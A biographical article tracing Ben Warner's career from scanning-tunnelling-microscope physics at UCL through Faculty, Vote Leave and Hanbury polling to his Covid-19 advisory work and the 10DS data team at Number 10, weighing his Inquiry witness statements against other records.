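# Ben Warner's career: physics, data science, Downing Street and Electric Twin

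## Physics, data science and election work, 2009 to 2019

Ben Warner is a British data scientist who trained as a physicist and advised Prime Minister Boris Johnson on data and technology during the Covid-19 pandemic. He took a physics degree at Oxford in 2009 and completed a doctorate at University College London (UCL) in 2014. In September 2015 he joined ASI Data Science, a London company co-founded by his brother Marc Warner and later renamed Faculty, and from 2016 he led a team there. He worked for Vote Leave, the official campaign to leave the European Union, in the June 2016 referendum. In September 2019 he moved to the consultancy Hanbury Strategy to work on polling. On 13 December 2019, the day after the general election, he joined the Prime Minister's office at Number 10 as a special adviser, a temporary civil servant who advises a minister. He left in May 2021 and in 2023 co-founded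 Electric Twin, which uses AI to simulate how people answer surveys.

Warner gave the fullest account of his early career in *First Witness Statement of Ben Warner* (Warner, 2023), written for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the public inquiry into the country's handling of the pandemic. *Second Witness Statement of Ben Warner* (Warner, 2025) repeats the account almost word for word. He was writing about later events and gave the decade before Number 10 only five short paragraphs. Other records add details he left out and contradict him on one date.

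### Physics at Oxford and UCL

Warner's Oxford degree was an MSci, a first degree that runs on to master's level. In both statements he wrote that he moved to UCL for his PhD in 2013. That cannot be right, because his affiliation was already UCL on *STM studies of Lanthanide Phthalocyanine molecules on metallic and thin-insulating surfaces*, a talk that El Hallak, Warner and colleagues contributed to the American Physical Society's meeting in March 2011. In 2013 he was first author, with El Hallak and colleagues, of another talk from the same group, *Exploring the magnetic properties of metallophthalocyanines on a thin insulator*. UCL's repository dates his thesis, *Engineering the properties of magnetic molecules through the interaction with the surface*, to 2014. A start in about 2010 fits all of this, and the 2013 date looks like a slip that he copied from the first statement into the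 second.

Warner used a scanning tunnelling microscope, in which a very sharp metal needle hovers less than a nanometre above a surface while the experimenter applies a voltage between them. Under classical physics, electrons could not cross the gap, but when it is only a few ångströms wide (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), a few cross through a quantum effect called tunnelling. The current drops roughly tenfold for every extra ångström, so a circuit that moves the needle up and down to keep the current steady can trace the surface atom by atom. *Probing Magnetic Excitations and Correlations in Single and Coupled Spin Systems* (2017) credits the design to Binnig, Rohrer, Gerber and Weibel in the early 1980s.

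The experimenter can also hold the needle above one molecule, sweep the voltage and record how the current responds. This shows the energies at which electrons pass through the molecule easily. Most of Warner's published work uses this method on molecules that contain a magnetic atom.

Warner, El Hallak and colleagues (2015) studied iron phthalocyanine, a flat molecule with an iron atom at its centre, in *Tunable magnetoresistance in an asymmetrically coupled single molecule junction*, the *Nature Nanotechnology* paper that he mentions in his statements. They put the molecules on copper coated with a single layer of copper nitride, a thin insulator, and measured the current through them one at a time. A higher voltage normally drives a larger current, but over some of the molecules they found a narrow band of voltages in which it drove a smaller one, an effect called negative differential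 resistance. Applying a magnetic field moved this band by up to 15 millivolts per tesla, or almost 0.1 volt at 6 tesla. That is about a hundred times the shift that a field normally causes in a molecule's energy levels.

The explanation lay in how the voltage divided across the junction. An electron travelling from the needle to the copper crosses two barriers, the vacuum above the molecule and the copper nitride below it, and nearly all of the voltage falls across the vacuum. The team worked out the proportion by warming the sample. Heat is known to blur a feature like this one by 3.5 in the units they used, but they measured about 225, roughly 65 times as much. Only about one sixty-fifth of the applied voltage therefore acts on the molecule's energy levels. If the magnetic field shifts a level by the equivalent of 0.23 millivolts per tesla, an ordinary amount, the experimenter has to change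 the applied voltage by 65 × 0.23, or about 15 millivolts, for each tesla to find the feature again. In the London Centre for Nanotechnology's *Using a Single Molecule to Create a New Magnetic Field Sensor*, Warner compared the effect to "a very lopsided see-saw".

The factor of 65 also explains why only 23 of the 184 molecules showed the effect. The molecules are stable only up to about 2.5 volts in either direction, which moves their levels by about 40 millivolts, so the effect appears only where a level already lies that close. The research centre presented the result as a step towards much smaller magnetic sensors for hard drives, though a working sensor was still a long way off. The team measured the molecules at low temperature, and the feature became shallower as they warmed the sample.

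Warner was an experimental physicist, though some profiles wrongly call him a theoretical one. According to the paper's contributions note, he carried out the experiments and analysed the results with Fadi El Hallak and Henning Prüser, while two colleagues did the theoretical calculations. El Hallak and Cyrus Hirjibehedin, Warner's doctoral supervisor, had conceived the experiments.

After the PhD he stayed at UCL as a postdoctoral researcher and then as a research fellow funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public body. He was still giving talks on iron phthalocyanine in March 2015, including *Using the binding site to control the magnetic and spintronic properties* (Warner, El Hallak and colleagues). One of his larger papers, *Sub-molecular modulation of a 4f driven Kondo resonance by surface-induced asymmetry* (Warner, El Hallak and colleagues, 2016), came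 out after he had left. It describes a molecule in which two flat rings hold an atom of dysprosium between them. The electrons that make dysprosium magnetic sit deep inside the atom, where a current can hardly reach them. With the molecule on bare copper, at 2.5 to 8 degrees above absolute zero, the team could detect these electrons through the Kondo effect. In this effect, electrons in a metal screen a magnetic atom and leave a mark in the current near zero voltage. The mark was stronger on one side of the molecule because the lower ring sits at an angle to the rows of copper atoms.

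### ASI Data Science and Faculty

Marc Warner is also a physicist. In his witness statement to the Inquiry, he lists a degree from Imperial College London, a PhD from UCL and a research fellowship at Harvard. In 2014 he founded the Advanced Skills Initiative, later renamed ASI Data Science, with Angie Ma and Andy Brookes. It began as a fellowship that trained people with science doctorates to become data scientists by giving them a real problem to solve for an outside organisation. In March 2015, for instance, one fellow helped the National Health Service understand what shapes patients' experience of GP surgeries. The company grew into a consultancy and software firm.

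Ben Warner was the kind of person the fellowship served, although he does not name it. He wrote that he went to ASI in September 2015 to study machine learning "to apply to my physics career". Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. He later told the interviewer Kay-McClean in *How I work* that he had originally wanted to be a physics professor, but became more interested in the problems of human behaviour he began to work on at ASI. He also spoke of ten years in experimental physics, which is possible only if he counted his undergraduate years.

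He took a full-time job at ASI as a data scientist and from 2016 was a principal who led a team. In *Ben Warner*, a short profile from those years, Meyer gives Warner's speciality as using open data to model "the characteristics of people and places". Open data means records that anyone may use, such as census tables. Meyer also mentions that Warner's PhD won the Marshall Stoneham prize. By Warner's own account, his clients included government, companies in the FTSE 100 and 250 share indices, and fast-growing start-ups.

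One piece of government work from this period is public. Warner helped to write "A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector", which the Government Digital Service and the Office for Artificial Intelligence published in June 2019. It is a cautious document. It advises public bodies to start from what the users of a service need and to ask whether AI is the right tool at all. The answer is more likely to be yes if:

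- the body holds enough data, and the data contain the information it needs;
- using those data is ethical and safe;
- the task is repetitive and too large for people to do by hand;
- staff could act on what the system tells them.

The guide also covers data quality, whether to build or buy a system, and the need to keep checking a system once it is running. It has a separate part on ethics. Warner wrote only that he helped, so his share of the text is unknown.

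ASI renamed itself Faculty in February 2019, and the company has said that it gave up political work that year. It had already won government contracts by then, and it won more during the pandemic. In January 2026 the consulting firm Accenture agreed to buy Faculty for more than £740 million, with Marc Warner to become Accenture's chief technology officer. Faculty is now an Accenture subsidiary. Ben Warner had left the company more than six years before the agreement.

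### Vote Leave

Dominic Cummings, who later brought Warner into Number 10, was the campaign director of Vote Leave. He had worked at the Department for Education until January 2014 and began to build the campaign in the summer of 2015. It went public that October, a month after Warner arrived at ASI. By the referendum on 23 June 2016, Warner had at most nine months' experience in data science.

Cummings described how the campaign used data in two long pieces. In an October 2016 blog post, he wrote that Vote Leave had hired physicists and had combined information that campaigns usually keep separate, from polls, canvassing, social media, online adverts and direct mail. The second piece, *Dominic Cummings: how the Brexit referendum was won*, reports about 125 million leaflets, about 12,000 active volunteers and nearly a billion targeted digital adverts, presumably counting each time an advert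 was shown.

Vote Leave began with private polls, run by the firm ICM, that regularly offered people a range of options on Europe, from strongly in to strongly out, because the answers revealed more than the referendum question alone. The campaign also tried what Cummings calls a new type of experimental polling. Tom Waterhouse, in an insider's account of the ground campaign for *The Spectator*, divides such work into finding supporters, motivating them and getting them to the polling station. Volunteers then knocked on doors, asked people how they meant to vote and entered the answers in the Voter Intention Collection System (VICS), canvassing software that Stein Fletcher had built for the campaign.

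No campaign can knock on every door, but modelling can help it choose which voters to contact. If canvassers and pollsters have answers from enough people, a data scientist can look for the traits that go with each answer, such as age, education or neighbourhood, and estimate how likely everyone else is to support the campaign. The campaign can then focus on people who are undecided, or who support it but might not vote. Cummings wrote that Vote Leave's drive to get out the vote used the polls, the ground campaign and social media to pick its targets, "all overseen by the data science team". He kept this work from Vote Leave's board and from MPs.

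The German broadcaster DW reported that Vote Leave spent more than £2.7 million on targeting adverts at particular groups of people on Facebook, and that it collected data on voters through online campaigns and an app that made a game of the referendum.

It is unclear whether any of this decided the result. About 600,000 people voting the other way would have reversed it, and with so small a margin almost anything could have been decisive. Cummings himself acknowledges this, warning that winners take their own theories too seriously and allowing that Leave may have won "regardless of or even despite" his ideas. Others doubted that the technology was special. In *The Vote Leave campaign wasn't as clever as it thinks it was*, Carrington (2016) describes trying VICS after Cummings released it to the public and being unimpressed. That was a fair test of the canvassing software, but it is little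 evidence about the modelling, which was separate work.

Little is documented about Warner's own role. In each statement he said only briefly that he "had worked on the Vote Leave campaign as a consultant in data science" while at ASI. Vote Leave paid ASI £114,000, a small sum compared with the Facebook budget. Press reports have since described him as a key figure in the campaign's computer modelling, which is consistent with a consultant's role.

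LSE, the London School of Economics, where Warner has an appointment until 2028, goes further and calls him "the architect of the data and marketing strategy". This doesn't fit well with how the campaign was organised. Cummings ran it, with Henry de Zoete as digital director, Thomas Borwick as chief technology officer and Paul Stephenson in charge of communications. A consultant may have more influence than his title suggests, particularly under a director who thought as highly of physicists as Cummings did. But LSE offers no evidence for the claim, and "marketing" covers a lot of work that Warner has never said he did, so "data science consultant" is the safer description.

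### Hanbury Strategy and the 2019 election

The connection with Cummings continued after the referendum. *The Guardian* reported in 2020 that Cummings's private company had paid Faculty £260,000 over 2018 and 2019. In July 2019 Boris Johnson became Prime Minister and made Cummings his senior adviser in Number 10. That September Warner left Faculty "to work on polling at Hanbury Strategy", a political consultancy co-founded by Paul Stephenson of Vote Leave. The timing fits Faculty's withdrawal from political work, although Warner does not give that as his reason.

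The Conservatives won 365 of the 650 seats in the election on 12 December. Three days later, under the headline "Leave campaign's data geek joins No 10", Tim Shipman reported in *The Sunday Times* that Cummings had brought Warner in to run the party's private computer model. Shipman also reported that the model had forecast 364 seats. LSE credits the forecast to Warner's team and calls its accuracy unprecedented.

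If the figure is right, the model did better than the best-known public forecasts. YouGov, a polling company, estimated the result in every constituency from a very large survey. Its late-November forecast gave the Conservatives 359 seats. Its final forecast, two days before the vote, gave them 339, with a likely range of 311 to 367. The broadcasters' exit poll, which has the advantage of questioning people who have just voted, gave them 368.

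The figure of 364 warrants caution because it became public only after the result was known, and because a campaign's model produces a new total whenever new polling comes in. It matters a good deal whether 364 was the forecast for weeks or only on the last night.

The other reason is that a seat total can be right by accident, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model predicts 364 Conservative seats, but the party loses 30 of those and wins 31 others. The total is 365, so the model is only one seat out, but its prediction is wrong in 61 constituencies, nearly one in ten. The same can happen when a modeller adds up probabilities. If the Conservatives have a 60 per cent chance in each of 100 seats, their expected total is 60. If they do win 60, the total is exactly right, but anyone who had marked all 100 as Conservative would have been wrong about 40 of them. For a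 party deciding where to send its money and volunteers, the individual seats matter more than the total. The Conservatives' model was private, so outsiders cannot check how accurate it was seat by seat.

Shipman's report is also hard to reconcile with Warner's written evidence to the Inquiry. Warner wrote that he was not a member of the Conservative Party and had "never had any involvement with political parties", but running a party's election model would be involvement in any ordinary sense.

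Warner's job at Hanbury may explain this. If the Conservatives were Hanbury's client, he could have built or run the model as the consultancy's employee without joining the party, working for it directly or holding any post in it. He may also have meant only that he was not a party person, since he was explaining to the Inquiry why he was an unusual choice as a special adviser, a job that normally goes to party people. But in the same sentence he mentioned Vote Leave, a cross-party campaign, and left out the election model, which counts against that reading. He repeated the sentence in October 2025. He does not name the client for his Hanbury polling in either statement, so the question remains open.

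## Joining Number 10 and the first Covid-19 lockdown, December 2019 to May 2020

Cummings brought Warner into Number 10 as a special adviser on 13 December 2019 because he thought the office needed more expertise in data, digital technology and analysis. Special advisers are exempt from the civil service's usual rule of political impartiality so that they can give ministers party-political help with policy and the press, but Warner did not do that kind of work. According to Warner, he was made a special adviser mainly because Number 10 could make such appointments quickly and easily. The post also let him report directly to Cummings and work across departments. Number 10 planned for him to improve its use of polling as well, but the pandemic got in the way.

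The Civil Service also found the arrangement odd. In about mid-February 2020, officials tried to make him an expert adviser instead. Warner objected because the change would affect his pay and he did not know by how much. He stayed a special adviser until he left. His official title was Chief Adviser to the Prime Minister on Digital and Data, but he says he learned this only in early 2021, from dealings with human resources, and never used the title at Number 10.

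When Warner arrived, Number 10 had an ordinary IT department and officials who worked on science and technology policy. By his account, it had nobody who specialised in science, analysis, data or technology, and it could not build its own data tools. He thought the Treasury and the Cabinet Office had the same gap. For the Treasury, this can only be true of science and technology. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 06 November 2023* (2023), Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser at the time, described an economics group with its own models and data on card spending.

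Warner's first substantial job was on High Speed Two (HS2), the planned railway from London to the Midlands and the north of England. He spent much of January 2020 with the policy team that was preparing the decision on the line, and checked that the analysis in the Prime Minister's papers was good enough. Johnson approved HS2 on 11 February, and the next day Warner went to the first Covid-19 meeting in his calendar.

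### The Nimbus exercise and SAGE

The meeting was Exercise Nimbus, in which ministers met in COBR, the government's emergency committee, to rehearse their response to a pandemic. Warner was an observer. The organisers set the scenario on 14 April, well into an epidemic, and used the "reasonable worst case", the most severe course that planners considered plausible. Half the population, 33.5 million people, fell ill and 2.5 per cent of them died, about 840,000 deaths. Ministers discussed how hospitals would choose between patients when they ran out of beds. Warner was struck by the scale of the threat, but he did not think the exercise had seriously tested the government's plans.

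On the way out, Warner suggested to Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, that he should come to SAGE. Vallance agreed, and Warner attended as an observer the next day, 13 February. He went to nearly every meeting until he left Number 10. He estimates that he spoke about ten times in all. More often he talked to members privately, to check that he had understood the science or to find out what was delaying them.

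The Nimbus charts had a single tall peak. Looking back, Warner took this as a sign that the government meant to mitigate the epidemic rather than suppress it. Mitigation slows the spread and lowers the peak, but the virus still passes through the population. Suppression cuts infections to a low level and keeps them there, which in March 2020 meant a lockdown.

There was a serious case for mitigation. According to Cummings (2023), in *Statement of Evidence to Covid Inquiry*, officials expected no vaccine in 2020, and perhaps none for years. They doubted that the public would accept a lockdown. Even if one worked, they thought, the virus would return when it ended, probably in winter, when hospitals are busiest. If they were right, suppression would cause great hardship and only postpone the deaths. The mitigation plan was weakest on hospital capacity, because a lower peak helps much less if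 it still far exceeds the number of beds.

Warner began to have doubts there. On 27 February he wrote to Vallance that the NHS did not seem to have started modelling. Vallance replied that it had modelled bed use but had not defined the inputs properly. On 2 March Warner received a draft of the government's Coronavirus Action Plan. He thinks he left a copy on a colleague's desk with a note reading "this is a comms plan, where is the real plan?"

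### The argument in numbers

Warner told the Inquiry that nobody needed a large simulation to compare the two strategies. At the hearing he agreed that he meant the kind of sum that the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse had said his undergraduates could do on a pocket calculator in a few minutes.

Suppose each infected person at first infects two others. Once half the population is immune, each case produces only one new case, and the epidemic begins to shrink. Infections continue past that point because the people already infected go on infecting others. The standard equation for the final share of the population infected, z, is z = 1 − e^(−Rz), where R is the number of people each case infects at the start. With R at 2, z is about 80 per cent.

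SAGE's worst case in late February also had 80 per cent of people infected, with 1 per cent of those infected dying. In a population of about 67 million, that is 53.6 million infections and 536,000 deaths.

Warner realised that this total was too low on its own assumptions. That many patients would fill the hospitals, and people who could have survived with treatment, including those with heart attacks and strokes, would die without it. He expected the death rate to double, which would bring deaths to about 1.07 million if it applied to everyone infected, or about 804,000 if it applied only to the half of patients who fell ill while the hospitals were full. The factor of two was a rough assumption, but the official estimates made no allowance for extra deaths caused by full hospitals.

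Cummings makes the same objection to the milder outcome that the government was aiming for. He reproduces a March 2020 COBR chart in which mitigation leads to about 250,000 deaths.

Around 8 to 10 March, Warner and his brother Marc discussed how every scenario then under consideration took the NHS far beyond its capacity. Marc thinks that Warner then phoned Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, and asked him to model scenarios that hospitals could manage. Warner does not remember the call, but Ferguson mentioned it in an email to him on 10 March. Ferguson also sent his modelling of the measures under discussion, in which demand for beds exceeded supply and 4,000 to 6,000 people died each day at the peak. His group now regarded the worst-case fatality rate as its best estimate.

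Ferguson wrote to Warner that there was a rational basis for the plan if the Prime Minister and Cabinet understood how many people would die and accepted that. He did not urge Warner to change it. According to Cummings, Ferguson also warned in the email that lockdown "could be worse than the disease". Ferguson thought the worst outcome would be to begin with mitigation, find the death toll unacceptable and change course in the middle of a crisis. Angela McLean, the Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser, made the same point to Warner around the same time and asked whether ministers had understood it. Warner thinks he promised to make sure they did.

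On 12 March, Mark Sedwill, the Cabinet Secretary and head of the Civil Service, suggested that the Prime Minister explain the government's Covid-19 plan by comparing it to chickenpox parties. According to Cummings, Warner replied that chickenpox was not spreading exponentially and killing thousands of people.

### From 13 March to lockdown

On Friday 13 March Warner began a paper arguing for a change of strategy. He also emailed Ferguson to ask whether the models left out the jump in deaths once hospitals were full. He remembers Ferguson agreeing, though he has no record of a reply.

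SAGE members concluded that day that the country had more cases than they had thought, because data had been reaching the modellers five to seven days late. Warner told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that they had also cut their estimate of the doubling time from six days to three. Lockdown began ten days after the meeting. In ten days, an epidemic grows about threefold if it doubles every six days and about tenfold if it doubles every three.

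Warner asked the meeting whether the planned measures were enough. By his account, Ferguson and two other members, John Edmunds and Jeremy Farrar, argued forcefully that they were not. The minutes are milder, recording that SAGE recognised a risk that the measures would not reduce demand on the NHS enough, and that the modelling group was to investigate. SAGE still expected broadly the same time to the peak.

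David Halpern, president of the Behavioural Insights Team, was sitting next to Warner. The Jersey Evening Post reported that Halpern wrote "We are not ready" in capitals on a piece of paper, and Warner leaned over and replaced "not ready" with an expletive. Halpern told the Inquiry that others at the meeting also thought the government should be pursuing suppression.

That evening, in the Prime Minister's office, Warner drew three curves on a whiteboard for Cummings and several officials. The highest showed an epidemic with no measures against it. The curve for the government's plan was lower but still rose above the line for NHS capacity. The third, "Plan B", rose and fell below that line.

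The next morning he wrote a briefing paper with Marc Warner and Laura Pimpin, an epidemiologist at Babylon Health. They combined Ferguson's figures with the NHS's count of its beds. They wrote that even with the best combination of measures under discussion, the NHS would be full within a month and 200,000 beds short at the peak. In the end they briefed Johnson from a second whiteboard. BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* includes a photograph of it, with a note that more than 100,000 people would die in corridors if the government did nothing.

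Warner first took Johnson through the data, and Cummings then explained what followed from it. Warner recalls broad agreement, including from Johnson, that the government had to move quickly to suppression. Cummings remembers more resistance from Johnson, who asked why his health secretary and his chief medical and scientific advisers were not telling him this. Marc Warner left thinking that a change was very likely, but that Johnson wanted to consult those advisers first.

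On 15 March Ferguson sent Warner modelling of measures strict enough for suppression, the first such modelling Warner knew of. McLean sent SAGE a graph almost identical to the one on the whiteboard. On 16 March Johnson told people to stop non-essential contact and travel. Schools closed later that week, followed by pubs, restaurants and gyms, and on 23 March Johnson announced the lockdown.

Witnesses disagree about how much Number 10 had decided over the weekend. Lee Cain, the director of communications, understood that it had agreed to a lockdown in principle, while Stuart Glassborow, an official in the Prime Minister's private office, did not. Warner remembers a clear move towards suppression but no agreement on the exact measures.

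From 16 or 17 March Warner worked from home under the household isolation rules and pressed his case by phone and email. On 19 March he wrote that deaths were the most reliable data and that intensive care would be full in 14 to 21 days. But people die two to three weeks after they catch the virus, so by the time anyone could tell from the deaths that the measures had failed, it would be too late to save the hospitals. He therefore asked what data they could get by the next day that would justify not having a lockdown, rather than the usual question of what data would justify one.

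### Warner's part in the decision

According to his own evidence, Warner did simple calculations with figures from Ferguson and the NHS, and he is "reasonably sure" that he did not formally oversee or commission any simulations in this period. This contradicts some short biographies, which credit him with leading the modelling that triggered lockdown. He told the hearing that he did not need his own papers after 15 March, because Ferguson had made the same points more rigorously.

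However, he may have prompted some of the modelling. Marc Warner's memory of the call to Ferguson suggests this, and Cummings wrote that the request for SAGE to model a lockdown followed Warner's discussions with Vallance on 13 and 14 March.

Cummings denies that Ferguson's results caused the change of plan, because he and others had already made up their minds, but he accepts that the results helped to persuade other people. Warner's account is consistent with this. Both men have an interest in being seen to have been right early, but Cummings's photographs of the whiteboards are timestamped 13 and 14 March, before Ferguson's email of 15 March. Warner helped to convince the Prime Minister with rough calculations, and the formal modelling then helped to persuade the rest of the government.

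Graham Medley, who sat on SAGE's modelling group, told the Inquiry that it became increasingly clear throughout February that the epidemic would overwhelm the NHS. Warner attended SAGE from the middle of that month but did not remember picking this up. He does not think he was arguing for a lockdown by 27 February, although he wrote a note that day about "locking down".

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on these decisions on 20 November 2025. Its chair, Heather Hallett, said the response of the UK's four governments was often "too little, too late" (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). She concluded that the lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what the governments had done and failed to do. The Inquiry found that a lockdown on 16 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England (Dunton, *Covid Inquiry*, 2025).

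That date was two days after the whiteboard briefing. The findings support Warner's evidence to the Inquiry that the government should have prepared for suppression once it saw what China or northern Italy was doing. They also suggest that by 14 March much of the damage was already hard to avoid.

### The criticism of spring 2020

In April 2020 *The Guardian* revealed that Cummings and Warner had been attending SAGE. Critics, including the former chief scientific adviser David King, objected that political advisers should not be involved in a group that gives independent scientific advice. Number 10 replied that the two men were not members, that they attended to understand the scientific debate, and that they only occasionally asked questions or offered help. In 2023 Warner still thought attending had been a good idea, because he needed to understand SAGE's advice and the evidence behind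 it.

His job title did not help him here, because it made him look like a political appointee to outsiders, though he had become a special adviser largely because it was quick. "Observer" also understates his part on 13 March, when by his own account his question started the discussion of whether the measures were enough. But the scientists who spoke up were arguing against the government's policy, so it is hard to see his question as political pressure on them to support it.

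The next complaint was about Faculty. In May 2020 *The Guardian* reported that the company had won seven government contracts in 18 months. Marc Warner told the Inquiry that Faculty won its main pandemic contract, with the NHS's technology unit NHSX, in open competition. This took place in December 2019, the month his brother joined Number 10, and the parties signed on 13 February 2020. Faculty did its early Covid-19 work under this contract. He said that civil service policy did not treat the family relationship as a conflict of interest. He had nonetheless disclosed it informally when he started work and formally on 1 April.

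In a 2021 *New Statesman* profile, *Without Marc Warner "thousands would be dead"*, Williams counted more than a dozen government contracts awarded to Faculty since 2018. Marc Warner denied any preferential treatment and pointed out that Faculty had worked with government long before Johnson became Prime Minister.

The dates partly support him, since most of the 18 months covered by the *Guardian* report fell before Ben Warner joined Number 10. But open competition for contracts does not resolve the question of access to government. By the time Marc Warner formally disclosed the relationship, he had attended the Prime Minister's briefing on 14 March and a SAGE meeting on 18 March while running a company under contract to the NHS.

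The government also bought opinion research under emergency rules that let it award contracts without competition. It hired Hanbury Strategy, which Warner had left in December, for about £648,000 of work that included polling on the pandemic. Public First, whose owners had worked with Cummings, ran focus groups under a contract worth up to £840,000.

The Good Law Project, a campaign group, challenged the Public First contract in court. In June 2021 the High Court accepted that the emergency justified awarding the contract without competition, but ruled it unlawful because of apparent bias. Apparent bias means that a fair-minded observer would see a real possibility of bias, whether or not there was any. The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling in January 2022. The case did not concern Hanbury's work.

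By his own account, Warner's role was to give advice. On 3 March 2020 he met officials who were running weekly polls with BMG Research and YouGov, and he encouraged them to use more companies and larger samples. Comparing companies exposes errors caused by one firm's methods, and larger samples let researchers study smaller groups. In a poll of 1,000 people, a group that makes up a tenth of the population has about 100 respondents and a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. In a poll of 5,000, it has about 500 respondents and a margin of about 4 points.

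Warner thought that polling increased afterwards, whether or not because of him. Some of the work went to Hanbury, his former employer, which he had left less than three months before the meeting. He did not mention Hanbury when he described the meeting to the Inquiry, and nothing in his account indicates that he had a say in hiring the firm.

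## Building a data team at Number 10 and leaving, May 2020 to May 2021

In about May 2020, after the government had published its plan for leaving the first lockdown, Warner and Cummings agreed that Warner would step back from the immediate Covid-19 response. He would instead work on how the whole of government used data and build a data science team in Number 10. Warner described the conversation in *Second Witness Statement of Ben Warner (Module 9)* (2025). He continued to do some work on the pandemic, and became more involved again in October 2020 and January 2021.

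### 10DS and the Innovation Fellowship

The new team was called 10DS, short for Number 10 data science and a pun on 10 Downing Street. That spring, Warner had watched analysts across central government work "hand to mouth", building slide packs manually and emailing documents to one another, because their departments had too few software engineers to automate the work. He wanted 10DS to do analysis for Number 10, challenge the analysis Number 10 received and push other departments to use data better.

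At first the team had only borrowed staff, who according to Warner came from the Prime Minister's Implementation Unit, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) and elsewhere, and worked inside other teams. Ben Henshall helped the government's emergency planners develop the dashboard of Covid-19 figures. Catherine Cutts, a data scientist on secondment from the private sector, joined the analysts of the Covid-19 Taskforce, the Cabinet Office unit that coordinated the response. She also led much of 10DS's pandemic work.

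In early June Warner concluded that the data team's main obstacle was the lack of a civil servant in charge. He thought he could do the job himself, but that officials would not rely on the team, or expect it to last, until a civil servant led it. He had just run into a similar problem at the Joint Biosecurity Centre, a new body for detecting outbreaks. He had told colleagues that its plan "seems nuts" because it reused systems and methods that had already failed. When he offered to help, the centre hesitated. He believed that Mark Sweeney, a senior official, felt unable to give work to a special adviser he could not hold accountable for it.

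Number 10 advertised the post in July and appointed Laura Gilbert around the third week of September. Warner had founded 10DS and led it for only a few months. He let Gilbert run it so that she could follow her own plan.

In *A No10 data science unit could create more problems than it solves*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Lloyd agreed that better use of data would help across government, but thought the new team raised questions about Number 10's role. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *What now for Downing Street’s data revolution?* (2020) was harsher about the wider programme, describing a growing gap between rhetoric and reality. It cited the algorithm that had standardised A-level grades and the first contact-tracing app, both of which the government had to abandon. The app is a poor example to hold against Warner, because he and his Number 10 colleagues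 had raised concerns about it and suggested the backup version, using Google and Apple's technology, that the government released in September.

Robert Harrison, who directed the Taskforce's analysis from October 2020, gave the best assessment of 10DS by someone who neither founded nor ran it. In *Witness Statement of Robert Harrison* (2025), he called Warner and Gilbert "key members of the collective analytical effort" and placed 10DS in the core group of analytical teams, alongside the Treasury and the ONS. 10DS was one of the teams that agreed the evidence for the February 2021 roadmap out of lockdown. Harrison was a close colleague and did not try to measure the team's results.

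The Number 10 Innovation Fellowship began as a pilot of around eight people while Warner was there. As he described it, a civil servant could discuss a hard technical problem in full detail with a fellow, who was also trusted by Number 10 and could explain the problem there. The title also helped, because people took it as permission to act. In *Permission to go*, a 2026 Government Transformation interview, Warner said the fellowship had become "a really powerful organisation with real momentum".

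However, he said, "I don't think we've built on the 10DS success sufficiently." He thought ministers had been wrong to move the Government Digital Service to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a small department with little power over the others.

Warner was judging his own work, but the later history of Harrison's team suggests a similar pattern. The team had 100 to 130 staff during the pandemic, and Harrison proposed a permanent successor with 159 staff. The government set up a smaller Joint Data and Analysis Centre in March 2022. By November 2025 Harrison believed the centre had about 35 people.

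### Reform across government

Warner also initiated a data steering group, chaired by the senior official Alex Chisholm, to remove obstacles to better use of data. The member most useful to him was Steve Barclay, the Treasury minister overseeing the spending review. Warner had no formal power over departments and had to rely on persuasion. He later wrote that his attempts to make data easier to share across government mostly failed to have the impact he hoped for. He had more faith in a shared data platform that the ONS was building.

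He spent much of his time finding weak analysis and asking why it was weak. In September 2020, for instance, he thought the officials planning Covid-19 testing had no way to tell whether one strategy was better than another. He asked whether it would be better to test care home workers every other day with a test that caught half of infections, or weekly with a perfect test whose results came four days late.

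On simple assumptions, the less sensitive test finds infections much sooner. A worker infected at a random time waits an average of 3.5 days for the weekly test and four more for the result, or 7.5 days in all. With the less sensitive test, the first chance of detection comes after an average of one day. That test has an even chance of missing the infection each time, so finding it takes two tests on average, which adds two days. If results are immediate, the total is three days. The real advantage would be smaller, because a test that misses someone once is more likely to miss the same person again.

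The following February he helped Simon Case, by then Cabinet Secretary, organise a review of the government's pandemic analysis. It identified five questions that still needed answers, including which restrictions worked and where people were catching the virus. Warner did not think the government ever truly answered any of them.

He had a part in two policies outside the pandemic. LSE says that he co-authored the Ten Point Plan for a Green Industrial Revolution, Johnson's climate and industry programme of November 2020. Warner told Government Transformation only that he "worked on" it, and complained that there was no survey data on many of the questions it raised and no time to collect any. In his second statement, he mentions working on net zero with the business department's analysts. This is good evidence that he contributed to the plan, but not that he co-authored it. On ARIA, the government's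 agency for funding high-risk research, he wrote only that he was involved in discussions.

### The October 2020 graph

In late October 2020, Cummings told a meeting in the Cabinet room that the consensus was for a four-week lockdown and asked whether anyone disagreed. Only Warner disagreed, because he thought four weeks would only return infections to their October level, when many areas had already needed tighter rules. He argued that the government should either impose a longer, stricter lockdown or not bother.

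He nevertheless helped to make the case for action. On 29 October he made three slides, which he called "a very simple story". The first showed recorded deaths. The second showed several academic groups' projections of deaths if nothing changed, which he believes he screenshotted from a working paper by SPI-M, SAGE's modelling group. The third combined the two graphs, resized to roughly the same scale. That evening an SPI-M official told him that the paper had not been through SAGE.

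A colleague circulated the slides before a meeting with Johnson the next morning. Afterwards Stuart Wainwright, of the Government Office for Science, objected that neither SPI-M nor SAGE had approved the graph. Warner agreed in principle but replied that the graph was better than anything based on his own calculations.

On 31 October Angela McLean told Warner by phone that newer data pointed to a lower R, and so a lower peak in deaths. They agreed that any presentation should use the existing worst-case scenarios instead. Warner went into the Cabinet room and told Johnson and his officials that the peak might be about half as high. He left Number 10 thinking the old graph would not appear in public, but the government showed it at the press conference. Warner considered it unfair that the scientists took the criticism, because people in government already knew the figures were out of date.

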